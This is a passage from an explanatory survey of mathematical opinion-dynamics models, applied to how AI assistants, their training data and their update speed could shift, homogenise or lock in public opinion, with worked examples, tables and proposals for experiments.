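x_i(t+1) = (1 - β_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t) + β_i a(t)

which is the fixed-voice equation with λ = 0. The new part is the assistant's own update:

a(t+1) = ρ a(t) + (1 - ρ) Σ_j ω_j x_j(t)

The training weight ω_j is how strongly person j's views are represented in the training data, and the weights add up to 1. The persistence ρ is the share of its old position that the assistant keeps, so the assistant updates slowly when ρ is high. Acemoglu and colleagues measure success by how close the final consensus is to the unweighted average of everyone's starting signals, which is the best estimate those signals allow.

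If x(0) is the list of starting opinions, ω the row of training weights and B the table with each person's reliance along its diagonal, the consensus is

x** = (ω + zW) x(0) / (1 + Σ_j z_j), where z = (1 - ρ) ω (I - (I - B)W)^-1

If everyone has the same reliance, β, the consensus is a mixture of two averages. The first is the training-weighted average of people's opinions before they talked, with weight β/(β + 1 - ρ). The second is the same average taken after people have influenced one another. At a reliance of 0.05, the first has a weight of 0.09 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.83 if ρ is 0.99. A slowly updated assistant therefore preserves people's independent information, while a quickly updated one mostly repeats opinions that the network has already changed.

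### The threshold in updating speed

Acemoglu and colleagues study segregation by dividing the population into a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large, people are five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group, and the signals average 1 in the majority and 0 in the minority. The best estimate is 0.667. Without an assistant, the population agrees on 0.759, an error of 0.092, because the majority hears too little from the minority.

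The table shows the error when the assistant's training data represent every person equally. Both groups have a reliance of 0.05 in the middle column, and the minority has a reliance of 0.5 in the last column.

| Persistence ρ | Error, equal reliance | Error, minority relies more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The assistant helps except when it updates quickly and the minority relies on it heavily. In that case, the population ends up worse informed than with no assistant. The majority's habits hardly change, but members of the minority now give half their attention to an assistant that mostly reflects the majority. The share of their attention that reaches their own group, directly or through the assistant, falls from 71 per cent to about 52 per cent.

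Acemoglu and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. A developer doesn't know exactly how segregated society is or which groups rely on the assistant most, so the developer looks for training weights that improve on having no assistant across a range of possibilities. The theorem shows that there is a threshold for ρ, which is at least 0.5. Below it, the weights that pass this test form a set of size zero, so the developer has no room for error. Above it, a range of weights works.

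The result is about robustness. An appendix shows that a suitable range of training weights exists for a society whose structure is known. Real assistants may also already be on the safe side of the threshold. If a round of discussion lasts a week and a company replaces its model twice a year, the equivalent ρ is very roughly 0.96. Assistants that search the web could respond much faster, because they pick up current opinion without retraining.

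A bigger problem with applying the threshold to public opinion is that it depends on DeGroot's rule. At equilibrium, a = ρa + (1 - ρ) Σ_j ω_j x_j, which simplifies to a = Σ_j ω_j x_j whatever ρ is. Speed matters under DeGroot's rule because starting opinions have a permanent effect, and an assistant that updates slowly retains their influence for longer. If everyone has some stubbornness, starting opinions don't affect the equilibrium, so updating speed changes only how long people take to reach it. Slower retraining would still matter as a policy if opinions never have time to settle.

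### Whose views go into the training data

Equal representation is unlikely in practice, since some groups write far more than others. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the assistant equally, it always makes learning worse if the majority's share of the training weight is above π²/(π² + 1), where π is the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. For a majority twice the size of the minority, this threshold is 80 per cent, while the majority makes up 67 per cent of the population. The damage also grows with segregation.

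Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably reduce the error. Suppose a developer gives it 70 per cent of the training weight, with ρ = 0.9 and a reliance of 0.05 in both groups. This reduces the error if people are five or ten times as likely to be linked to their own group as to the other. In a fully mixed society, which has no imbalance to correct, it raises the error from zero to 0.122. When people are twenty times as likely to be linked to their own group, it raises the error from 0.122 to 0.131, because the network corrects the assistant's tilt towards the minority too slowly and the consensus ends up too close to the minority's view.

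The paper favors using a set of local assistants instead. In this version there are two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. A local assistant learns about a topic only from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on the assistant more than the other group does. These assistants always improve learning on both topics compared with having none. Replacing them with one global assistant makes learning worse on at least one topic.

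The second result follows from adding the errors on the two topics. On each topic, the group that knows about it starts at the truth, 1, and the other group starts at 0. A global assistant uses the same training weights for both topics, so if the first group has a weight of 0.7 in the consensus on both, the error is 0.3 on its own topic and 0.7 on the other group's. The two errors always add up to 1. With local assistants they add up to less than 1, so at least one error must be smaller than with the global assistant.

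The theorem is an argument against using the same weights for every topic. One large model could still learn medicine mainly from doctors and farming mainly from farmers, which would give it the local assistants' advantage. The starting values also matter, because the theorem's model treats people who know nothing as if they were reporting a 0. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about whether a single company's assistant is worse than several competing ones.

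### Lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about false beliefs that no later evidence can correct. People in its model keep receiving new, accurate but noisy measurements of an unknown quantity, so they should eventually find the right answer. They also tell the assistant what they believe, and it combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result back to them.

The trouble is double counting. Users treat the assistant's report as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. The assistant then treats their reinforced confidence as new evidence too. Let u be the extent to which each user trusts the assistant's stated confidence, and v the extent to which the assistant trusts each user's. With N - 1 users and one assistant, Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone reaches the truth if

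(N - 1)uv ≤ 1

and that nobody does if it is greater than 1. (They call the two trust values λ1 and λ2, which have nothing to do with stubbornness.)

The product on the left is the factor by which stated confidence grows on each trip from the users to the assistant and back. With 100 users and trust values of 0.11, it is 1.21. Fifty trips multiply the weight of the earliest beliefs by almost 14,000, while a new measurement still counts only once. Chance errors in the first few measurements therefore decide the outcome. In terms of the fixed-voice model, reliance rises towards 1 instead of staying constant, because the assistant sounds more certain every round.

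With a billion users, even tiny amounts of trust would seem to exceed the limit because the assistant adds up users' confidence, as if a million people who had all read the same article were a million independent witnesses. If it averages their confidence instead, v is 1/(N - 1) and the condition for lock-in becomes u > 1, which means users would have to trust the assistant's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, where they note that people trust each member of a large group less than they would a friend.

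Their simulations use language models instead of equations. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as population decline. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's views and broadcast a summary. On each of the four topics, opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure, the agents began in two opposed groups with an average near the middle and ended around 0.9.

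Balanced averaging can't produce this shift, because it would leave the group near the middle. Something else moved the agents, perhaps GPT-4.1 Nano's own leanings or its tendency to be swayed more by one side's arguments. The simulated people had no new evidence to counter the shift, and nobody retrained a model between rounds. So the simulations show that a group of language models can reach an extreme position through its own discussion, but they don't test the equation.

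### The evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for the feedback loop in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models, collected through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

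If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when a new model version, trained on newer human data, replaces an old one. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the team could test. Over the longer term, however, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

A second analysis followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for time, language and other factors. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two (p = 0.035 and p = 0.030). On the main measure, p was 0.07. None of the six results is significant if we divide the usual 0.05 threshold by six to correct for multiple tests. That correction is strict for overlapping measures, and the consistent direction adds some support, but the evidence is still weak.

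The measure also can't distinguish an opponent of abortion from a supporter if both ask about it, because it records which subjects people raise and not what they think about them. And a new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the age of its data. People may use it more often for tasks it does better. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own users.

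### Whether convergence is harmful

The three teams would judge the same outcome differently. In the two-person example, the predictive loop narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.03, which Wu and colleagues count as homogenisation. But if the innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 were two noisy estimates of a fact, Acemoglu and colleagues' best estimate would be 0.5. The same narrowing would then make both people better informed, because it moves each of them from 0.1 away from that estimate to less than 0.015 away.

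Qiu and colleagues would ask whether the pair could still change their minds if new evidence appeared. The pair could do so in the predictive loop, because innate opinions keep a small weight as long as p is below 1. The harm Qiu and colleagues describe requires people to become too confident. Neither of the other models represents confidence, because each opinion in them is just a number, with no degree of certainty attached.

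Questions of value may have no true answer, in which case an objection to convergence has to rest on the value of disagreement rather than on error or falsehood. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) make one version of this argument about writing style in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*. A writer who adopts an AI system's style gains clarity but makes everyone else's writing a little less distinctive. Writers ignore this effect on others, so in the model they conform more than would be best for the group. Conformity in political opinions might do similar harm, for instance by leaving fewer people to make the case against a popular policy, but the paper doesn't study that.

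Thejaswi and colleagues also separate the effect of retraining from the effect of sharing one system. If all writers conform to the same degree, retraining the shared system on their writing changes the style they converge towards but not the final differences between them. Similarly, in the fixed-voice model, the gap between the two camps narrows by the same amount whatever the assistant's position, so training the assistant on people's opinions changes its position but not how much the gap narrows.

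### Does training follow current opinion?

All three models assume that a retrained assistant reflects what people now think. The assumption suits a recommender system that learns from recent clicks. But language models learn from text accumulated over many years. Developers also filter this text and then train the model further on material they choose.

The best evidence comes from models with public training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the training documents for three families of open models and compared the views in them with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy areas, the average correlation was 0.88. The models leaned strongly in the same direction as the documents on topics such as environmental protection, and were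 mostly near balance on topics such as law and order, where the documents were also nearly balanced.

So models' positions are correlated with their training data. But the comparison covers only eight policy areas, and the correlation wasn't significant for one of the three families. Ceron and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that changing the data would change the model. They also compared topics, not changes over time, so their results can't show whether a model's positions change when public opinion does.

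The documents also don't represent the public equally. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. In the text used for the first stage of training, the ratio was between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1. The four collections from this stage had very similar leanings (an average correlation of 0.96), although developers had filtered them differently. Filtering changed the strength of the lean on some issues but not its direction. If this holds for commercial models, competing companies' models may end up with similar positions even if they are trained on different data.

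Developers' choices seem to matter more in the later stages of training. For the one model family with public data from those stages, the ratio was 6.28 to 1 in the example answers the model learned to imitate and 4.46 to 1 in the comparisons that taught it which answers people prefer. These collections contained a smaller share of political text, but that text was more one-sided. A developer can also set a position without retraining, by giving the model instructions like those in Fisher and colleagues' experiment.

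A simple way to allow for this is to let a share τ of the assistant's position follow the average expressed opinion, while the company sets the rest at a_0:

a = (1 - τ)a_0 + τ × average x

If each person gives as much influence as they receive, training on public opinion changes the average in the same way as mirroring does. The assistant has the same effect on the average as one with a fixed opinion a_0 and a reliance of β(1 - τ). With a_0 at 0.6, the reference population's average settles at 0.421 when τ is 0, 0.411 when τ is 0.5 and 0.400 when τ is 1. Training on public opinion therefore weakens a company's slant rather than amplifying it. Unlike mirroring, it leaves the gap between the camps at 0.385 in all three cases, because everyone still hears the same answer.

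Dilution fails if the training text over-represents one side. Suppose the company sets nothing (τ = 1), but four fifths of the text comes from the camp with the higher opinions. The assistant's position is then about 0.53, and the population's average opinion rises to 0.413. The population has moved towards the people who write the most, although nobody decided that it should.

The share τ also affects how much expressed opinion moves when innate opinions change. If everyone's innate opinion rose by 0.1, the average expressed opinion would rise by 0.1 with an assistant that tracked that average perfectly, but by only 0.09 with a fixed assistant. An assistant trained mostly on old text would behave like the fixed one until its training data reflected the change.

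## Changing influence weights, and whether the model can be tested

The calculations so far keep influence weights fixed and use stubbornness values that nobody has measured in the general public. Friedkin and Johnsen measured both the weights and stubbornness in small groups, where the model predicted final opinions well.

### Tests on people

Their experiments used choice dilemmas, which ask how confident someone would need to be before choosing a risky option with a high payoff over a safer one with a low payoff. In groups of two to four, people wrote down their answers privately, discussed the question until their opinions settled, and answered again. They then reported how much each of the others had influenced them.

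In *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016) used this design with 30 groups of four students, and each group discussed 15 dilemmas. After every discussion, each participant divided 100 units of influence between themselves and the other members, which gave the researchers W directly. They assumed that stubbornness, λ_i, equals W_ii, the share a person kept, rather than measuring it separately. Under this assumption, someone who keeps 60 units takes 60 per cent of each new opinion from their initial opinion, 24 per cent from their own latest opinion and 16 per cent from other people's latest opinions.

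The researchers did not fit any parameters to the final opinions, but predicted and actual final opinions still had a correlation of 0.87. The correlation for changes of opinion was 0.81, so the model accounts for about two thirds of the variation in how people moved. Changes are harder to predict than final opinions, because the final opinion of anyone who never moves is easy to get right. People moved slightly further than predicted, about 1.16 points for each predicted point.

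However, participants reported who had influenced them after they knew everyone's final opinion. Someone who had moved towards another member may have credited that member because of the move. The correlations therefore show that people's accounts of influence fit their opinions, but not that weights measured beforehand would predict those opinions. A study described in *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) has the same weakness, because its participants judged how threatening an object was before they handed out 100 chips according to who had convinced them.

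The students kept about 64 of their 100 units on average, which implies a stubbornness of 0.64. If that held for the reference population, with reliance still at 0.05, the assistant's pull would be 0.027 instead of 0.104. But the students discussed hypothetical choices for only about ten minutes, so applying their figure to a whole electorate would be risky.

Stubbornness also changed with experience. Participants who had influenced their group on earlier issues kept more units on later ones, and this effect grew. A person with an average share of influence of 0.35 kept about 5 more units than a person with 0.25 after the first issue, and about 17 more after the fourteenth. In *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, Friedkin and Bullo later applied the model to questions with a correct answer. In *The Dynamics of Opinion*, Medina (2017) reports Friedkin's summary that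 openness to influence depends on the issue and that charisma or authority can outweigh expertise.

*Network science on belief system dynamics under logic constraints* (Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2016) extends the model to beliefs that depend on one another. A second table of weights, alongside W, sets how much each belief depends on the others. The paper uses the example of Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003, in which he argued that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, that they were a real danger, and that an invasion would be just. If the last two beliefs depend entirely on the first, a population that starts out sure only of the first becomes sure of all three. If the first then proves false, confidence in all three collapses.

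American polls moved in the same directions. Support for the invasion surged in the spring of 2003, and a strong majority later concluded that the war had been based on incorrect assumptions. The polls illustrate the model but don't test it, because the researchers simulated the population and neither measured anyone's weights nor fitted the model to the polls.

Evidence from large online populations is weaker still. In 2017, Proskurnikov and Tempo noted that researchers had rigorously analysed only a few models of social processes and had paid even less attention to testing them experimentally. Much of the later work in earlier sections uses a real network but assumes everything else. In the simulations of AI editing and of predictive platforms, for instance, researchers didn't compare the model's output with what the networks' users later thought, so the results don't show how well the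 model predicts opinions.

A proper test would estimate the weights from one period and predict each person's opinion in the next. The predictions would also have to be more accurate than a forecast that nobody changes. For example, if opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3 and change over a year by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05, last year's opinions alone have a correlation of about 0.99 with this year's.

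### Why opinions alone don't reveal the weights

Suppose a survey finds that two people with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 have settled at 0.4 and 0.6. In the earlier example, a stubbornness of 0.5 produced this result when each person listened only to the other. If people also give weight to their own last opinion, other combinations of stubbornness and weights produce it too.

| Stubbornness λ | Weight on own last opinion W_ii | Person 1 after one round | Equilibrium opinions | Assistant's pull |
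|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.065 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.095 |
| 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.174 |

The last column shows what would happen if both people also used an assistant that supplied 3.5 per cent of each new opinion, as in the reference population. The immediate effect measured in a persuasion experiment would be the same in every row, as would the opinions recorded in a survey before people began using the assistant. Yet the pull is more than two and a half times as large in the last row as in the first.

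Assuming that λ_i equals W_ii removes this ambiguity by selecting one combination, which here has a stubbornness of 0.38. But a person can be slow to change their mind without being attached to their initial opinion. First-round opinions differ between the rows, so frequent surveys could help distinguish the combinations if researchers knew how long a round lasts. Surveys taken after opinions have settled cannot distinguish them, however many issues they cover.

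Data on more issues would help to show who influences whom. If weights stayed the same, three issues could be enough to estimate the weights of one member of a group of four, but someone who listens to 100 people would require about 100 issues. The small-group experiments suggest that stubbornness would change long before the hundredth issue.

Estimating stubbornness is difficult even when agents are designed to follow the model. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, gave AI agents numerical beliefs that change by a rule based on Friedkin and Johnsen's, then tried to recover each agent's stubbornness from its conversations. They ranked seven levels of stubbornness correctly for all four language models they tested, but underestimated the values, putting the highest, 32, at between 25 and 30. They also had to discard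 exchanges in which the listener already nearly agreed with the speaker, because these barely change anyone's belief, however stubborn they are. Researchers who study the public have a harder task, since they can't look up a speaker's exact belief as Akbar and colleagues could.

Shared news can also be mistaken for influence between people. Suppose the two people have never met, but both take a third of their opinion from their innate view and two thirds from a news programme at 0.5. They also settle at 0.4 and 0.6. An analyst who saw only their opinions could conclude that they had influenced each other. A campaign that relied on this conclusion would fail, because changing one person's innate opinion would have no effect on the other.

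Assistants make this confusion more likely, because two friends who ask the same assistant about a tax proposal may come to agree without discussing it.

### Why reliance on an assistant changes

Users choose when to consult an assistant and on what, so their reliance β can differ by topic. Someone might ask about unfamiliar subjects but not about abortion, for example. Suppose people in the reference population have a β of 0.14 on one topic and 0.005 on two others. Using the average β of 0.05 would give a pull of 0.104 on every topic, but the actual pulls are 0.246 on the first and 0.012 on each of the others.

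Trust also changes with experience. A user who catches an assistant in an obvious error may stop asking, while one who gets good medical advice may start to trust it on politics. Friedkin and colleagues note that people may defend themselves against unsettling information by becoming less open to influence, changing how much weight they give each source, or retreating to sources that confirm their views. Their model does not include these responses.

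The assistant's behaviour may also affect stubbornness. In the small groups, people who won arguments became harder to influence. If winning arguments with an assistant has the same effect, an assistant that usually gives way would make its users more stubborn with everyone else too.

Usage data wouldn't solve the problem, because they measure exposure, not influence. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for AI agents, which have limited attention and may take in only the most prominent messages they receive. Liu, Zhang and colleagues prove that when attention is narrow enough and one pair of sources dominates, the group's joint estimate is worth no more than eight independent opinions, however many agents there are. The theorem isn't about people, but people also don't absorb everything they read.

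### What changes when the weights can change

One alternative to fixed weights is bounded confidence, in which people ignore any opinion too far from their own. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model to a simulation of this kind, usually with 100 people. Some people listen only to other people, some also listen to the language model, and some rely on it completely.

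Average opinion still moves towards the language model's position, as the fixed-voice model predicts. In the Friedkin-Johnsen example with two camps, sharing one assistant narrowed the gap between them. But Li and colleagues find 38.6 per cent more diversity of opinion when everyone relies partly on the language model than when nobody uses it, although complete reliance produces consensus.

A two-person example shows how a shared assistant can divide people. Suppose two people without innate opinions start at 0.4 and 0.6, and each ignores any opinion more than 0.22 away from their own. Without an assistant, they average their opinions and meet at 0.5. If an assistant at 0.8 is added, only the second person is close enough to be influenced by it at first.

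- If the assistant gets half the weight in a listener's new opinion, the second person moves slowly enough to bring the first along, and both end at 0.8.
- If it gets three quarters, the second person jumps to 0.725 while the first moves to 0.5. They can no longer hear each other, and they settle at 0.5 and 0.8.

The more influential assistant therefore changes the average opinion less, which can't happen in the fixed-voice model. Li and colleagues assumed the thresholds and shares of users that their percentages depend on, so the percentages are less informative than the fact that such reversals are possible.

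Disarò and Valcher (2023), in *On an extension of the Friedkin-Johnsen model*, keep innate opinions but recalculate the weights in every round. On a single topic, people give positive weight to those on their own side of the neutral point and equally large negative weight to those on the other side. Disarò and Valcher prove that opinions still settle, but nobody changes sides, and contact with an opponent can make a moderate more extreme. For example, if the neutral point is 0.5, two people with innate opinions of 0.4 and 0.9 and a stubbornness of 0.5 end at 0.325 and 0.825, which leaves the moderate further from neutral.

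An assistant would then push its opponents' opinions further from its own. If everyone in the reference population had an innate opinion of 0.4, an assistant at 0.8 would lower the average to about 0.38 under this rule. With fixed weights, it would raise the average to about 0.44.

The persuasion experiments are evidence against both alternatives, at least for single conversations. In Britain, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further towards it than the average participant did. A strict confidence limit predicts no movement from those furthest away, and negative weights predict movement away from the chatbot. But participants had agreed to have the conversation. In ordinary life, people may stop using an assistant whose answers they dislike, so a confidence limit could still operate through their choice of source.

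### An experiment with people and AI agents

Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, observed opinions in networks that mixed humans and AI. Each position in a five-by-five grid started with a statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it.

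Gaubert and colleagues tested one network of 200 people and another of 100 people and 100 AI agents, with every agent running Grok-4-Fast. They ran each of these networks once, and a network of only AI agents 21 times. They coded each statement as -1, 0 or 1 and measured polarisation by the variance of these values.

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
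| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| People and AI agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| AI agents only | 21 | 0.36 (average) | 0.33 (average) |

The mixed network ended with the least polarisation, but the difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval for the AI-only average runs from 0.22 to 0.49, which implies that single runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3. The gap between the mixed and the human network is only 0.25. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary and say they need more runs.

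The design also can't test the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Each participant took part only once, so nobody had an innate opinion to return to over several rounds. The task asked people what the group would accept, not what they believed themselves. When Gaubert and colleagues told the AI agents to give their own opinions instead, average polarisation rose from 0.36 to 0.57.

### Why groups of language models can't stand in for people

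Simulated groups are much easier to repeat, and several studies discussed earlier use language models in place of people. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) tested which opinion models describe such groups. They assigned 30 agents views on climate change, vaccines or gun control, let them exchange posts, and fitted eight opinion models to the results. All the agents in a group ran the same language model, from the Llama, Qwen or Gemma family.

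The Friedkin-Johnsen model did no better than DeGroot's. Adding a term that draws every agent towards one shared opinion reduced the error in the predicted average by up to 88 per cent. This term has the same form as a fixed voice that everyone hears, but it comes from the language model's own leanings or from the way the researchers measured opinions. With the fitted weights, the formula for the pull gives at least 0.88 for every language model and topic. The views that Probine and colleagues assigned to the agents therefore had little effect on the opinions the agents settled on.

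In the fitted models, the weight on an agent's initial opinion never exceeds 0.04, while the students in the small-group experiments reported an average of 0.64. The two methods are too different to compare exactly, but the contrast is a good reason not to estimate human stubbornness from AI agents. Probine and colleagues warn against using groups of language models as substitutes for people without separate evidence. Their result may also depend on the prompts, which kept reminding agents of their assigned views.

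A close fit wouldn't be enough to confirm the model either. In a test with stubborn camps at the extremes, the agents built by Akbar and colleagues closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium, with an R² between 0.93 and 0.99. But the researchers had programmed the agents to follow a rule of that kind, so the match shows only that the software works.

Even with the rule built in, errors in expressing and reading opinions could determine the outcome. When Akbar and colleagues made all the agents easy to influence, opinions that initially averaged 0.50 converged at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. A researcher who couldn't see the agents' numerical beliefs might have mistaken this shift for a finding about society.

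### A test that could separate the explanations

A convincing test needs a change in what the assistant says that is unrelated to people's existing opinions, and participants whom the change can reach only through other people.

The long trial suggested earlier could do both if a company randomly assigned whole regions to two versions of its assistant. Assigning regions is better than assigning individual users, because friends with different versions would pass on opposing influences that partly cancel out. The versions would be equally accurate but lead with different considerations on a few policy questions. Researchers would survey users and their non-using friends in every region before, during and after the trial. They would have to recruit the friends before the trial began, so that the assistant's behaviour couldn't affect who counted as a non-user.

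The table shows what the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts if half the people in each region use the assistant, users have a reliance of 0.05, everyone in a region listens equally to everyone else there, and the two versions' positions differ by 0.2.

| Stubbornness λ | Difference among users | Difference among non-users | Non-users' difference as a share of users' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 82% |
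| 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 54% |
| 0.64 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 22% |

When reliance is low, the last column hardly depends on it, so the column can be used to estimate how much people influence one another. If users moved but their friends did not, the network would not be amplifying anything. The experiment would also measure the pull on users and non-users directly, so researchers wouldn't have to choose between combinations of λ and W that produce the same opinions.

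Two additions would test other assumptions of the model.

- A third version with a more distant position would test whether influence is proportional to distance. With fixed weights, doubling the difference doubles the shift. With bounded confidence the shift could disappear, and with negative weights it could reverse.
- Records of how often people ask about each topic, collected with their consent, would show whether users abandon a version they disagree with.

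The main difficulty is the number of people needed. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.3, the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.008 among non-users would require about 24,000 non-users for each version. People in the same region tend to resemble one another, which raises the number, but comparing each person with their own earlier answers lowers it. Friendships across regional borders would make the measured difference smaller than the true one.

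Secretly giving regions different political answers would also be hard to defend, especially near an election. The trial would need informed participants, outside oversight and issues that aren't about to go to a vote. A company could instead release an ordinary update to regions in random order. This would avoid a deliberate slant but work only if the update happened to change the assistant's position on some question by enough to detect.

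## Comparing the intervention points inside the model

λ and β will remain uncertain until somebody runs a trial like that. We can still compare interventions by using the fixed-voice formula to calculate how much each would reduce the shift in the average opinion, q(a - average s). In the reference population, this shift is about 0.0209.

### Who controls what

The assistant's position depends mainly on the developer that trains the model and the deployer, the company that builds it into a product. A deployer may need only one sentence of instructions to change it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* audits the feature on X in which Grok explains a post, using the instructions X has published. Tsirtsis and colleagues collected 1,170 of Grok's claims about 78 posts on abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice. Grok supported the pro-life posts more often, by an estimated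 24 percentage points.

One of X's four guidelines is to offer "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Including it raised the difference by about 20 points, and the difference was not statistically significant without it. The posts date from 2016 and a language model judged which side each claim took, so the exact figures may not apply to other topics. But only the instructions changed, so the comparison is good evidence of the deployer's control. The guideline affected how often Grok echoed each side more than how often it contradicted them, so one instruction can change both position and mirroring.

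Users decide how much to rely on an assistant, though product design and competing sources affect that choice. Their stubbornness depends partly on how much they already know about an issue and how confident they are. Social platforms influence who listens to whom. Developers influence mirroring through training, and they decide how often to update the model.

### The same changes in two populations

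The table shows the shift that remains after each change. The last column is for a population with a reliance of 0.4, slightly above the highest value we derived from the persuasion experiments.

| Change | Shift at β = 0.05 | Shift at β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0209 | 0.0966 |
| Halve the gap between a and the average innate opinion | 0.0104 | 0.0483 |
| Halve reliance | 0.0110 | 0.0636 |
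| Raise everyone's stubbornness by a tenth | 0.0184 | 0.0896 |
| Move 1 per cent of people's innate opinions by 0.2, away from the assistant | 0.0191 | 0.0955 |
| Change who listens to whom, keeping influence balanced | 0.0209 | 0.0966 |

Halving the gap halves the shift exactly, while halving reliance reduces it by slightly less than half. Reliance can be halved if each person uses the assistant half as much or if half the users give it up. If everyone listens equally to everyone else, the average shift is 0.0110 in both cases, but in the second, the remaining users shift by 0.0143 and the people who gave it up by 0.0077.

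Switching to a rival can reduce the shift more than giving the assistant up. If people transfer a quarter of their reliance to a rival whose position is 0.2, the weighted position falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and the shift halves. If they replace that quarter with conversation, the shift falls only to 0.0161. In Out and colleagues' formula for two opposed media sources, the shift is proportional to 2α - 1, where α is the larger source's share of the audience, so it also halves when that share falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

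Changing innate opinions directly has little effect because only 1 per cent of people change theirs. A change of 0.2 in their innate opinions shifts the average innate opinion by 0.002 and the average expressed opinion by 1 - q times that, or about 0.0018.

The calculation assumes that the people have typical influence. Miyauchi, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics* that a person's actual weight is the sum of their column in the matrix that turns innate opinions into equilibrium ones. If the 1 per cent had column sums ten times the average, moving them by 0.2 would change the average opinion by 0.018, nearly as much as the assistant does. Finding such people is again the seed selection problem.

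Stubborn people also have more weight than others, so persuading them has a larger effect, although it is harder to do. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) studies networks where any two people give each other the same weight but differ in how strongly they hold to their innate opinions. It shows that, on a scale that includes negative numbers, if the innate opinions weighted by stubbornness add up to zero, so do the equilibrium opinions with the same weights. The same isn't generally true of unweighted sums. In a fully mixed population with an average stubbornness of 0.3, moving a group with a stubbornness of 0.6 that makes up 1 per cent of the population changes the average opinion by 0.0036, twice as much as moving the same number of people with average stubbornness.

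### Whose stubbornness changes

The figure for stubbornness depends on everyone changing by the same proportion. Suppose the reference population consists of two equal camps with innate opinions of 0.1 and 0.7, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. The average opinion is 0.421 with the assistant. Raising everyone's stubbornness from 0.30 to 0.33 lowers it to 0.418. If only the lower camp becomes more stubborn, from 0.30 to 0.36, average stubbornness rises just as much but the average opinion falls to 0.394. If only the upper camp becomes more stubborn by the same amount, the average opinion rises to 0.443.

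So a campaign that made one side more sceptical could move public opinion further than the assistant had. This fits Abebe and colleagues' finding that changes in stubbornness can greatly alter the sum of opinions. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (2020) considers a planner who sets everyone's stubbornness within a permitted range to make that sum as low as possible. According to Miyauchi and colleagues, the planner can find the best solution by improving one person's setting at a time, provided there is no limit on how many people they can change.

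Ranking these changes by effect doesn't rank them by value for money, because the model doesn't include the cost of making them. A developer can alter *a* for everyone at once, while raising stubbornness by a tenth means changing how millions of people respond to what they hear. Miyauchi and colleagues describe a version by Marumo and colleagues that limits the total change in stubbornness, since the unrestricted solution could be too expensive to carry out.

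### Why the order depends on the starting point

The table compares changes of different sizes, such as halving reliance and raising stubbornness by a tenth. If each quantity changes by a tenth in the direction that weakens the assistant, the shift falls by these amounts:

| Change of a tenth | Fall at β = 0.05 | Fall at β = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stubbornness | 11.8% | 7.2% |
| Smaller gap between a and the average innate opinion | 10.0% | 10.0% |
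| Lower reliance | 9.0% | 5.4% |

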